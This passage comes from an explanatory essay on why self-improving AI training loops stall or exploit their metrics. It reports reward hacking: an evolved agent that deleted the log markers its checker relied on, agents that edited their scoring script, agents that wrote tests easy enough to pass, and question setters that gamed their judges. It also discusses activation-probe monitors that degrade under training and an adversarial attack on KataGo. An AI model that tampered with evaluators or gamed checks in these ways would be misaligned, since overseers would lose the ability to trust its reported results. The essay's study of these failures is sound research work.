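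Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together, which is closer to overfitting. Outside their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude had built under close human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted faulty programs. Its developers had relied on a test suite that contained only valid programs, so part of the goal went unmeasured even without an exploit.

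More search didn't close the gap, and more tests didn't always help. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task widened by 25 points. Wang's second condition may explain the difference. A better test helps when the agent can write the fix, and the compiler task may have been too hard for the agent.

In both studies, the loop improves a program the agent is writing, while the agent stays the same. The studies therefore provide evidence about metrics and gates, but not about what happens when an agent's own code changes.

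### When the evaluator lies within the agent's reach

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests an improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. The system tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

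Zhang and colleagues also used the system to address a fault in their agents, which sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a test suite, when they hadn't. The metric relied on markers in the agent's logs that recorded real tool use. One descendant removed the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and received a perfect score without fixing the fault, because the checker could no longer detect false claims. This was the same kind of tampering as H59's in Eurisko, and in both cases the researchers found it by reading what the program had changed.

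In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often agents try to alter their evaluator. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks and a workspace that included the scoring script. The instructions asked only for a better score and didn't suggest changing the script, but the agents tried to change it in half of the episodes. When the researchers used a protected copy of the script to compute the score, none of these edits affected the score. This protection made the median episode 25–31% longer.

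The overall rate of one half is weak evidence about current agents, because the models tested, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and several generations old. The rate was 50% for each model, and each ran equally often in two agent designs, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never. Any edit to the script counted as an attempt, even a clumsy one. Every episode started from a fresh workspace, so the experiment couldn't show whether exploits accumulate over rounds. Still, as in Wu and Tang's runs, the models altered the scoring code without being prompted.

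### Agents that write their own tests

In some loops the agent has to write its own tests because nobody has specified the task in enough detail. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* studies this with five Atari video games. Over ten rounds, a language model rewrote both a game-playing program and the tests the program had to pass. The researchers separately measured the program's true performance under slightly altered game conditions that the agent couldn't observe.

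They ran seven models on the five games. In all 35 combinations the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but 15 of the programs played worse than choosing moves at random. The altered conditions may explain some of the gap, but they can't be the main explanation where a program did no better than chance, as with the six that got the lowest possible score at Pong.

The paper distinguishes two failures. In a "failure to discover", the agent stalls without ever finding a useful strategy, but its tests are so easy that it passes them anyway. In a "failure to retain", the agent finds a good strategy and then loses it in later edits. One run on the game Breakout reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the program kept passing nearly all of its own tests. Allowing the tests only to become stricter didn't help, because an agent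 can add demanding tests of the wrong thing.

A hidden comparison between the old and new versions reduced the losses. With the same number of proposals, four models averaged 7.7 points on Breakout without any gate and 15.4 with the hidden comparison. They averaged 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests and kept the old version after a failure, so most of the gain in that experiment came from being able to reject a new version. The hidden comparison had a much larger advantage in the paper's main experiment, which didn't equalise the number of proposals.

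All three set-ups reached similar peak scores, which suggests that the gates preserved good strategies but didn't help the agent find better ones. In a longer run, the hidden comparison accepted two early versions and then rejected all 19 later ones, so the loop stalled instead of repeatedly losing its gains as it had without the gate. The second accepted version had looked slightly better than the first on the hidden comparison but was actually worse, so the true score stayed at 13.8, below the first version's 17.6.

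### Building on gains, or just trying many times

One recent loop avoided both failures for longer. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also from Weco, describes an eight-day run that rewrote an agent for machine-learning and optimisation tasks. The agent could see one score while it worked, but the gate used hidden scores to accept or reject each rewritten agent. The gate accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

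The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four outside benchmarks. On separate tasks that involved speeding up programs for graphics chips, the share of results with reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' version. The loop hadn't selected for this directly. A plausible reason is that choosing solutions that only exploit the visible score doesn't improve an agent's hidden scores.

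It's less clear that the improvements built on one another. In 100 scores drawn at random with no trend, the best score so far would still rise about four times after the first draw. This run had seven accepted rewrites, and two further runs had two and four, an average of 4.3, so repeated sampling alone would produce about as many. The timing of the seven rewrites is slightly better evidence that they built on one another, because five came from the tenth proposal onwards, where chance would give about two.

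The outside benchmarks show that the later agents really were better than the first one. But the agent from step 47 did best on two of the four and the final agent on the other two, so the second half of the run brought no consistent gain on these benchmarks. The agent that did the rewriting stayed the same throughout the main run. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the discovered agents, it kept finding improvements, but they couldn't establish that it was better at this than the engineers' version.

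A direct test would give independent attempts the same budget as the loop. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) makes comparisons of this kind on mathematical problems, agent designs and machine-learning competitions, and finds that simple methods such as repeated sampling match or beat elaborate evolutionary systems. Where this holds, the best score rises because more attempts are made, and the loop has gained little from its earlier rounds.

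Making independent attempts also means that a poor early choice spoils only one of them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes agents that settled on a research direction within 10 hours and kept to it despite negative reviews. These agents stalled without exploiting a metric. Better feedback alone wouldn't have been enough, because they didn't act on the feedback they had.

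## Evaluators trained together with the model

If a model learns to exploit a fixed evaluator, designers can train the evaluator too. They can train a judge on the model's latest outputs, or train a second model to write harder questions as the first one improves. Researchers call this coevolution, after the biological term for species that adapt to each other. Danny Hillis showed its promise in 1990 by evolving sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons and swaps that put numbers in order. With ordinary tests, his best network for sorting 16 numbers needed 65 comparisons. When he also evolved the tests, selecting those that exposed faulty networks, he found a network that needed 61, one more than the best then known.

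A moving target is harder to exploit, but it also makes the score much harder to read.

### A score that depends on the opponent

When a second learner trains alongside the model, the score of a model version x changes from f(x) to f(x, o), where o is the current opponent, such as a judge or a model that sets questions. If o changes, x can stop being a local optimum even though x is the same, and the model's score can fall even as the model improves.

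Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop of this kind from two copies of one model. The setter writes maths problems, and the solver answers each of them several times and trains on the majority answer. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the setter's reward is

min(s, 1 − s) − repetition penalty

so it earns most from questions that split the solver's attempts in half.

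*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) modified this loop and tested successive solvers on 200 questions from each round, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference.

| Solver at the start of round | Accuracy on that round's new questions | Accuracy on round 1's questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 47.0% | 58.0% |

Accuracy on new questions stayed near 50% because the setter targets that level, and it would have stayed there even if neither model had learned anything. The improvement shows up only on the fixed questions. In a related loop, described in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's reward drops sharply whenever the setter supplies new questions, so even a falling score doesn't mean the solver is getting worse.

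### Cycling, disengagement and mediocre stable states

Research on coevolution has identified several ways in which two learners can keep training without getting anywhere.

In cycling, each version beats the last but the sequence returns to where it began. If a program always plays rock, a successor trained to beat it plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the third plays rock again. Each successor always beats its predecessor, but only breaks even on average against an opponent that plays the three moves equally often. Cycling differs from a local optimum because some change always raises the score.

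Keeping old opponents helps in a game like rock-paper-scissors. If each new version trains to beat the whole record of earlier ones, the moves in that record approach equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. The latest version still plays a single move, so the designers have to keep the whole collection to benefit.

Disengagement happens when one side wins so easily that the other gets no useful signal. If a setter earns a point whenever the solver fails, it scores highest by asking impossible questions. GRPO makes no update when all the attempts in a group receive the same reward. With eight attempts per question, 99% of groups contain both successes and failures if the solver succeeds half the time, but only 8% do if it succeeds 1% of the time. The solver then stops improving while the setter's score is at its maximum. To prevent this, R-Zero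 favors questions on which the solver's answers are evenly split.

Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described "mediocre stable states" in 1998. Here both sides settle into behaviour that rewards them without making either any better. Suppose a setter can ask easy or hard questions, a solver can practise for either kind, and both receive the same reward:

| | Solver practises easy questions | Solver practises hard questions |
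|---|---|---|
| Setter asks easy questions | 2 | 0 |
| Setter asks hard questions | 0 | 3 |

Once the two models settle on easy questions, either one loses by changing alone. Both would gain by changing together, but most of these loops train one model while holding the other fixed. Settling on easy questions is therefore a local optimum in the sense defined earlier, though it wouldn't be if a single step could change both models.

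### Superhuman Go programs

Go should suit coevolution unusually well, because its rules determine the winner and one player's gain is the other's loss. KataGo, an open-source program, learned mostly by playing itself and became far stronger than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. In results published in 2023, the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

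The adversary won by setting a trap rather than by playing Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the method and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

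The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, but amateurs can easily beat the adversary. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings, a 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so a rating based only on the games between the adversary and KataGo would make the adversary by far the best player of the three.

Self-play therefore measured how well KataGo did against opponents that played like KataGo. Such opponents probably almost never set up the attack, so KataGo would have lost few training games because of the weakness. Any copy that had discovered the attack would have won more games, so the score rewarded finding it, but the search didn't find it. Whether this is a local optimum depends on how large a change counts as one step, but in practice the loop could keep raising KataGo's rating without repairing the fault.

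In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three later defences with newly trained adversaries and found that the defences helped only against known attacks.

| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions from the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

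The nine-round defence matters most here because the program coevolved with an opponent dedicated to finding its faults. The program learned to resist the adversaries it had met, but not the general pattern, and most of the effective new attacks were still variants of the capture of a ring. A co-trained adversary is therefore a useful source of training data, but the model's record against it is weak evidence of how the model will fare against a new one.

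### Why gains from self-made questions fade

Huang, Yu and colleagues report that three rounds of R-Zero raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning by 3.81 points. When Li, He and colleagues ran R-Zero for longer on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's average on seven maths benchmarks peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, close to the 42.6 it scored before R-Zero training.

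They attribute the decline to repetition that the penalty misses. R-Zero groups questions from the same batch that share many words, and penalises each question by the size of its group. The setter can avoid the penalty by reusing questions from earlier batches, or by changing a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. In their runs, the penalty fell while repetition increased. By round five, GPT-4o judged 84% of questions equivalent to one from an earlier round, up from 71%. The setter is exploiting its metric, and its reuse of old questions resembles cycling.

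*R-Diverse* keeps a memory of earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. It translates each question into a short program that solves it and compares the programs, so a change of story or wording makes little difference. Each round also includes some old questions to prevent forgetting. Over five rounds the maths average rose to 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory component and 50.5 without the comparison of programs.

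*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a competing study, tested both methods and found a smaller gain. *R-Diverse* peaked at 49.82 and R-Zero at 49.10, a difference of 0.72 points, compared with 3.5 in the original paper. The two papers' tests must have differed, because the untrained model scored 46.2 in this study and 42.6 in the original. More variety probably helps, but we don't know by how much.

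Li, Huang and colleagues confirmed that R-Zero's questions were repetitive. In a sample of 200 questions from its fifth round, three types of problem accounted for 59.5%, and R-Zero's word-based grouping had split the most common type into 22 groups. If a type makes up 30% of a batch, the penalty for each of its questions should be 0.3. Splitting the type evenly into 22 groups reduces that penalty to about 0.014, which is negligible compared with a maximum reward of 0.5.

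They also found that many questions had no valid answer, because they contradicted themselves or left out a necessary condition. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of the questions valid in round one but only 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's filter increased the share of invalid questions, because it keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's attempts agree, and attempts at a question with no valid answer tend to give different answers. In round five, only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter were valid, which implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

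To test whether this did harm, they trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. The model scored 49.9 on the maths benchmarks after training with the repaired questions, and 46.5 after training with the invalid ones, which was barely above its score before training. This is good evidence that invalid questions hold the solver back, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, may also have improved the questions in other ways.

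R-Quest first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions, then uses the solver's verdicts in the setter's reward. After ten rounds, it scored 5.75 points above the untrained model, whereas R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. But the solver learned to recognise invalid questions by training on labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, and it kept training on those labels in every round. The loop therefore stayed stable with the help of outside information, even though it made no new calls to GPT-5.6 Sol.

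### Training the judge as well

*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a loop in which one model learned to set questions, answer them by searching Wikipedia and judge the answers. The question setter's reward was the entropy of the judge's verdicts on the solver's attempts, so it was highest when the judge accepted half of them.

When the researchers didn't train the judging role, the loop worked for two cycles. In the third, the setter began to write questions that were extremely hard or had no answer. The judge's verdicts on these were close to random, which gave the setter a high reward. The reward is 0.29 bits for a question that the solver gets right 95% of the time, and the maximum of 1 bit for an unanswerable question if the judge is equally likely to mark the answer right or wrong. The solver learned nothing from such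 questions, and its accuracy on real test questions levelled off.

Training the judge between rounds greatly reduced the problem and let the solver improve for longer, but progress still levelled off after several rounds. In the third round, the researchers added real data to the judge's training, equal to 1% of the data used to train a comparable search agent. The solver's accuracy then rose further.

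The result is consistent with Rentschler and Roberts's finding that a few true answers stabilised their self-judging model. The contribution of the self-made data is unclear, though, because Sun and colleagues describe the reference verdicts used to train the judge first as the judge's own scores and later as rule-based checks. If the verdicts were the judge's own, training may mainly have made its judgments more consistent, whereas rule-based checks would have given it independent information throughout.

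*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) avoids labels based on the judge's scores and trains the judge on two other kinds. The first marks the solver's answer as better than the setter's, because only the solver has practised answering. The second marks an answer assembled from solved sub-problems as better than one written in a single attempt. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked the labels, it agreed with the first kind 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. Its agreement with the second kind began at 21% and passed 50% in the fourth round, so most of those labels were probably wrong early on.

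Despite this, the loop improved for ten rounds. A version with a frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then stalled, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. The frozen version still achieved about 82% of the full gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The title includes the phrase "zero data", but the judge started as an existing reward model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of preferences. Co-training extended the use of that outside information but did not replace it.

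### What anchors the Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* tests evaluators separately from the agents they score. It divides a search over agents' code into epochs. During an epoch, one fixed evaluator scores all the agents, while the search develops candidate evaluators and tests them on examples with human or objective labels. A candidate replaces the current evaluator at the end of the epoch only if it does better on those examples. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

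If every measured accuracy is within η of the true one, a replacement can lower the evaluator's accuracy by at most 2η. With measurements accurate to within three percentage points, each replacement could lower accuracy by up to six points, and these losses could add up over several epochs. The guarantee also covers only the labelled examples, so a reviewer can be accurate on human papers and still have a weakness that the current writing agent exploits.

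The main comparison is with a similar search whose evaluators never change.

| Task | Fixed evaluators | Co-evolved evaluators | What marked the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | Hidden benchmark tasks with tests |
| Polyglot, programming exercises | 69.9% | 71.7% | Hidden benchmark tasks with tests |
| Scientific papers accepted | 21.8% | 38.8% | Four AI reviewers |
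| Olympiad proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | Three AI graders |

The coding results are the most convincing because they were graded by executable tests. But the pass rates reported for the two searches on DeepSWE are all multiples of 1/28. If the test set had only 28 tasks, the gap between the two agents could be as small as two tasks.

The proof result is mixed. The agent that scored 4.33 came from a search that used four times as many tokens. A search that used fewer tokens produced an agent that scored 3.73, the same as the fixed-evaluator search. A pipeline designed by people scored 4.07 but wrote a larger number of fully correct proofs. Without the grader that evolved in the same system, the best evolved agent's score falls to 4.03, against 4.08 for the human-designed pipeline.

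No human reviewer read the generated papers. The acceptance rate was higher with all four AI reviewers, three of which came from outside the co-evolved search, so the writer didn't just learn one reviewer's quirks. But Zhou's experiments showed that several judges can share a tendency to accept plausible errors, and these four could share it too.

The system does try to find such weaknesses. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Each time the reviewer was replaced, the new system collected AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The final reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate, roughly 30%, and agreed with the human accept-or-reject decisions 80% of the time. However, equal rates are fair only if the AI-written and human papers are equally good,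 which nobody has established.

A loop can train its evaluator alongside the model without letting the model control it, but this requires some information that neither can change. A memory of old opponents helps against cycling, and a reward for intermediate difficulty helps against disengagement, but neither method distinguishes difficult questions from unanswerable ones, or better papers from more persuasive ones. The loops that improved for longest all had outside labels or a judge trained on them. The Go results also show that these labels need to keep covering new kinds of failure, because an evaluator trained on past attacks may still miss new ones.

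### Do two learned parties drift into cooperation?

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) reject co-trained evaluators altogether in *Survival is the Only Reward*. They claim that a model paired with an adversary or a checker tends to slide into "reward hacking via tacit cooperation", a mediocre stable state in which each learns to do what the other rewards.

Dodgson and colleagues support the claim by citing an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025). That paper proposes rewarding a model for a measurable resource, such as the disk space it controls, and doesn't test a model against a learned checker. The later paper's experiments use disk space as the selection signal, so they don't test the claim either.

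Whether two parties can gain by cooperating depends on their rewards. In R-Zero, the solver's average reward on a question is s, the share of attempts that match the majority. Without the repetition penalty, the setter's reward is min(s, 1 − s). Whenever s is at least one half, the two add up to

s + (1 − s) = 1

so one can gain only at the other's expense. When s is below one half, both gain from more agreement, but their shared interest ends at the halfway point. The invalid questions that damaged R-Zero gave the setter a high reward and the solver little to learn. That is one learner exploiting a flawed score, not two learners cooperating.

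The failure in Sun and colleagues' loop has the same form. The setter exploited the judge's random verdicts, and the solver gained nothing. Self-judging models can also exploit a judge that wasn't trained with them, since the untrained judge in Zhou's experiments accepted the later wrong answers too. Any co-trained pair can be checked the same way, by scoring the outputs with a frozen copy of the old evaluator. If it gives the same inflated scores, the evaluator's learning didn't cause them.

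The claim that a model and its evaluator will learn to collude is more plausible when both are rewarded for agreeing, as a model's attempts are under a majority vote. The Atari agents that wrote both their programs and their tests are another close example. Both cases involve one model in two roles, so they show that shared incentives are dangerous, but not that two separate learners will discover how to collude.

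A purely competitive reward removes the incentive to cooperate, but it doesn't ensure that either player will expose the other's weaknesses, as KataGo's self-play shows.

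## What keeps a loop improving, and at what cost

Stalling and metric exploitation call for nearly opposite remedies. Fixing a stalled loop means getting it to produce or accept candidates that it currently doesn't, whereas a loop that exploits its metric has to reject candidates that it now accepts.

### Getting a stalled loop to move

The simplest remedy is to restart from a different starting point. In the five-block trap described earlier, a hill climber reaches the best string from about 0.3% of starting points, so it would need about 336 random restarts on average. These take little compute for a 20-bit string, but one run of a self-training loop can take days. A restart also discards the loop's real gains, and it may change little if the model starts from the same weights and trains on the same problems.

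Simulated annealing keeps those gains and accepts occasional losses instead. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) uses a mild version of this idea for an agent that revises its own skills and memory. The loop can continue from a version with one fewer success than the best so far, but returns to the best version if a new one has at least two fewer. This limits the damage, but it also prevents the search from crossing a deep valley. In the four-bit trap, the same rule would send the search back after the second flip, two flips short of the best string.

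Larger changes can skip the worse versions that lie between the current version and a better one, but they leave many more candidates to check. A language model reduces that number because it proposes a few plausible edits instead of trying every combination. In Wang's robot loop, the agent spent many rounds adjusting geometric rules for finding the top shelf, while a different vision model found it in all four recorded views. But a gate that accepts a large change accepts every part of it, including any harmful parts.

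An archive keeps weaker candidates as starting points. MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015) divides candidates into cells by some feature of their behaviour and keeps the best one in each cell. On the four-bit trap, with one cell for each possible number of ones, the search starts from 0000 and at each step flips a random bit in a randomly chosen stored string. The string 0111 scores zero but stays in the archive because no other string with three ones scores higher. The search reaches 1111 after about 26 flips on average, whereas the hill climber never leaves 0000.

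The designer has to know that the number of ones matters, just as someone using novelty search has to know which differences to reward. Archives also grow quickly, and counting the ones in each of five blocks separately would take 5⁵ = 3,125 cells. Some of the best evidence that archives help agents comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved much less when it always built on its latest agent.

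Rewards for variety have a mixed record, as the experiments with entropy showed, partly because different faults can produce the same warning sign. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes two failures in which the spread of rewards within a group of attempts at the same problem falls to zero. In the first, entropy drops from about 0.4 to below 0.05 and the outputs become identical. The guide recommends an entropy bonus, a smaller learning rate or looser clipping, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster. In the second, all the attempts earn the same reward, and the guide recommends changing the problems or drawing at least 16 attempts for each. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, going from 8 attempts to 16 raises the chance of getting both successes and failures from 34% to 56%, but doubles the compute needed for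 sampling.

A loop can also stall because its measurements no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. When progress stops, the loop in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) changes the measurements that guide training. It keeps a change that improves either of two scores, as long as a fixed anchor doesn't fall by more than a small tolerance. Accepting a gain on either score makes it easier for a useless change to pass by chance. If such a change has a 50% chance of appearing to raise each score, and the scores are independent, it passes 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a single score.

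### Keeping the metric close to the goal

The most reliable remedy for exploitation is a source of truth outside the model. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a language model with 4 billion parameters trains on tasks it proposed itself, but an interpreter, the program that runs code, determines the right answers. The model's accuracy on a fresh exam roughly doubled. This works only for tasks whose answers a computer can determine. A judge can cover more tasks, but one that commits to its own answer first is limited by its own ability, and one trained alongside the model is limited by the labels it learned from.

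The paper also describes a fuller loop with stricter protection. The model can't reach the programs that check its work, and an audit withholds attempts that touched hidden material. A new version replaces the old one only if it does better on unseen material, keeps earlier gains, still performs well on general tasks and behaves the same after installation as it did after training. The main experiments used a simpler gate, so the doubled accuracy isn't evidence for these checks. Atinafu and Cohen's protected scoring script is better evidence that such barriers work, though it also made the episodes longer. Protecting a test doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing.

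Held-out checks catch some of those errors, but their main drawback is the number of edits they reject. The gate kept four of the 32 edits proposed for *Veritas*, and two of those only changed how the system delivered its results on particular benchmarks. Checks also become less reliable when they reuse the same examples. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that REUSE, a method designed to limit this problem, reduced the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero in live experiments. A gate that rejects every edit would also have no false promotions, so a rate of zero is not enough to recommend a gate.

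Pairing the old and new versions on the same tasks reduces chance error, so a check needs fewer tasks, though it doesn't correct a flawed test. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) runs both versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds and bases its gate on the differences in their results. Suppose each version succeeds on half of 300 tasks. If each had its own set of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 4.1 percentage points. If they share the tasks and disagree on only 10% of them, it is 1.8 points. The separate comparison would need five times as many tasks per version to be as precise.

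Training can limit drift by penalising KL divergence from an earlier model, on the theory that a metric is most trustworthy near the outputs its designers examined. *What Broke & Why* recommends such a penalty for models that earn reward by repeating themselves. Early stopping ends training before performance on the intended goal starts to fall. In Lin's code experiments, early stopping improved plain REINFORCE but not GRPO on average, and a KL penalty lowered the scores.

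### Reading the model's internal state

A hidden-state monitor checks for exploitation inside the model instead of in its score. It usually uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) propose using activations to check for exploitation before the model finishes its answer.

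*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a probe's reading as a penalty during training. In its number task, a model could earn the full reward by opening a forbidden file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in a given range. The penalty suppressed hacking, and the effect carried over to chess. Removing the attempts that broke the rule did not reliably prevent hacking.

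But training against the probe made it less reliable, as Goodhart's law would suggest. New probes fitted at each checkpoint scored 0.97–0.98, where 1 is perfect, so the trained model still represented the difference between hacking and honest work. The test used attempts written by the original model, so it can't show whether a new probe would recognise a kind of cheating that appeared only during training.

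*Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for an earlier warning, an internal state that represents a task going badly. The researchers identified this state without any examples of hacking, then changed it artificially and concluded that it drives hacking. This suggests how a shortage of honest reward could lead a language model to exploit its metric. A monitor based on this state could also take less work to build, since developers would not have to collect examples of cheating first. However, it would need a second check, because a model can be failing at a task without cheating.

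### Limits that stop exploits also stop discoveries

A limit on drift holds back rare good answers as well as rare exploits. The earlier model gives a common answer 90% of the time, the best answer 1% and a useless one 9%, with rewards of 0.6, 1 and 0. If training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, the final policy follows the sharpening formula given earlier, with the reward in place of the model's own score. With β = 0.2, the best answer reaches only 7.6%, so the penalty keeps the loop stalled on the common answer. With β = 0.05, it reaches 97%. If the 1% answer is instead an exploit that the metric scores at 1, the percentages are the same, but the tighter limit now helps by keeping the exploit rare.

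Early stopping has the same problem. In that example, exact training without a penalty takes hundreds of steps to make the best answer common. A rule that stops training when the mean reward levels off near 0.6 would end the run before the model switches to the best answer.

A wider search is more likely to find both exploits and real improvements. If each turns up once in 1,000 proposals, a run of 100 proposals has about a 10% chance of finding an exploit and the same chance of finding an improvement. In a run of 1,000, each chance rises to 63%. Weco's coding experiments fit this pattern, since the gap between visible and hidden gains more than doubled between step 10 and step 100. A more capable searcher may also exploit more. In PostTrainBench, a test of agents that train language models, the best agent also had the most contamination, meaning it let test material into the training data,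 according to Stash's list of research papers, *RSI's failure modes are getting characterized*.

It therefore makes sense to improve the evaluator before widening the search, and to set limits such as β using a held-out check instead of the metric. Without a check that can distinguish exploits from improvements, changing a limit only allows more or less of both.

### What no automatic gate can guarantee

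Even an evaluator with the right goal can misjudge changes. Moser and colleagues prove that if candidate changes can depend on the gate's decision, any automatic gate that always answers will accept some change that isn't an improvement or reject one that is.

Their proof treats agents as programs. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program p outputs 0. The gate V looks at p and a candidate q, and returns 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. Now let q be a program that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what would justify the verdict:

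q outputs 0 if V(p, q) = 1

q outputs 1 if V(p, q) = 0

If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1 and would have been an improvement. Either way the gate is wrong. A program can refer to its own code in this way because of Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in logic.

The obvious ways around the proof don't work. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that only has to find one improvement in a stream of proposals also fails, even if it can read the code that generates them. They show the same for a gate that makes random choices, if it must be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but that candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its decisions.

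For a single gate, the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a general procedure for deciding what programs do. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that real agents often produce such candidates. Ofria's digital organisms are a loose analogy. They behaved differently inside and outside the test, but they responded to its inputs rather than to whether they passed.

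The theorem allows several designs. A gate can avoid all false acceptances if it is allowed to miss improvements. The Gödel machine does this by requiring a proof before it accepts a change, and Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements.

A gate can also handle only a fixed number of proposals, with a fixed running time for each, so that it can test them all and make no mistakes about the time-limited score. The trick with q fails here because q has to run the gate, which takes longer than q's time limit, so q times out and scores 0. But the guarantee covers only the time-limited score, and the earlier chain of updates that traded slow correct answers for fast ones passed this kind of gate. It is an open question how fast such a loss can grow between occasional longer tests if the proposer adapts to their schedule.

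The theorem doesn't cover human review, because a person isn't a computable procedure in the sense the proof uses. People could therefore help, but the theorem doesn't show that they would judge correctly.

### Training converges on what the verifier knows

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* analyses loops in which a model trains on its own outputs after a verifier has removed the bad ones. This filtering can prevent collapse and bring early gains, but in the long run the model converges on the verifier's "knowledge center". According to Stash's summary, the model can keep improving indefinitely only if the verifier is perfect.

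Suppose the right value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, and each round of filtering moves the model halfway to that estimate. A model that starts at 6 moves to 7.5, then 8.25, and approaches 9, so its error shrinks from 4 toward 1. A model that starts at 9.8 moves to 9.4, then 9.2, and its error grows from 0.2 toward 1. The same verifier therefore helps a weak model and harms a strong one, and a loop that begins with real gains will stall as the model's error approaches the verifier's.

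The proof covers linear regression, which is far simpler than training a language model. The ceiling is higher than it may sound, because it depends on how well the verifier can check answers, not on whether it can produce them. A test suite can confirm that a program works even if nobody on the team could have written it. With an error-free answer key, the ceiling on correctness is perfect accuracy, though the loop can still stall well below it.

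### Evolution as a slow outer loop

If every evaluator makes errors, something has to correct the evaluators. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that slower selection based on actual outcomes can do this. An animal learns quickly during its life from signals such as pain and pleasure, which are only rough proxies for survival and reproduction. Evolution works much more slowly, but animals with badly misleading signals leave fewer descendants. Markets act on firms in a similar way. Managers can plan by flawed measures for years, but a firm that loses money for long enough goes bankrupt.

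The outer loop is hard to game because it selects by results. It is also wasteful, because it needs many competing lineages and each lifetime or bankruptcy provides very little information. Survival is only a proxy for what people want, so a developer who copied this design would still have to make survival depend on useful work.

Dodgson and colleagues tried to build a self-training loop on this principle. Their agents, based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, wrote code to free storage in a network of simulated computers, and the loop trained the next version on the attempts that gained space. Three lineages each ran to version 13, using the same procedure up to version 5. After that, the lineage named Terese trained on all its earlier data, Miri on data from the last three rounds, and Katalin on data from three of its most successful rounds. The table shows the average space, in gigabytes,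 that each took over per run in separate tests.

| Version | Terese | Miri | Katalin |
|---|---|---|---|
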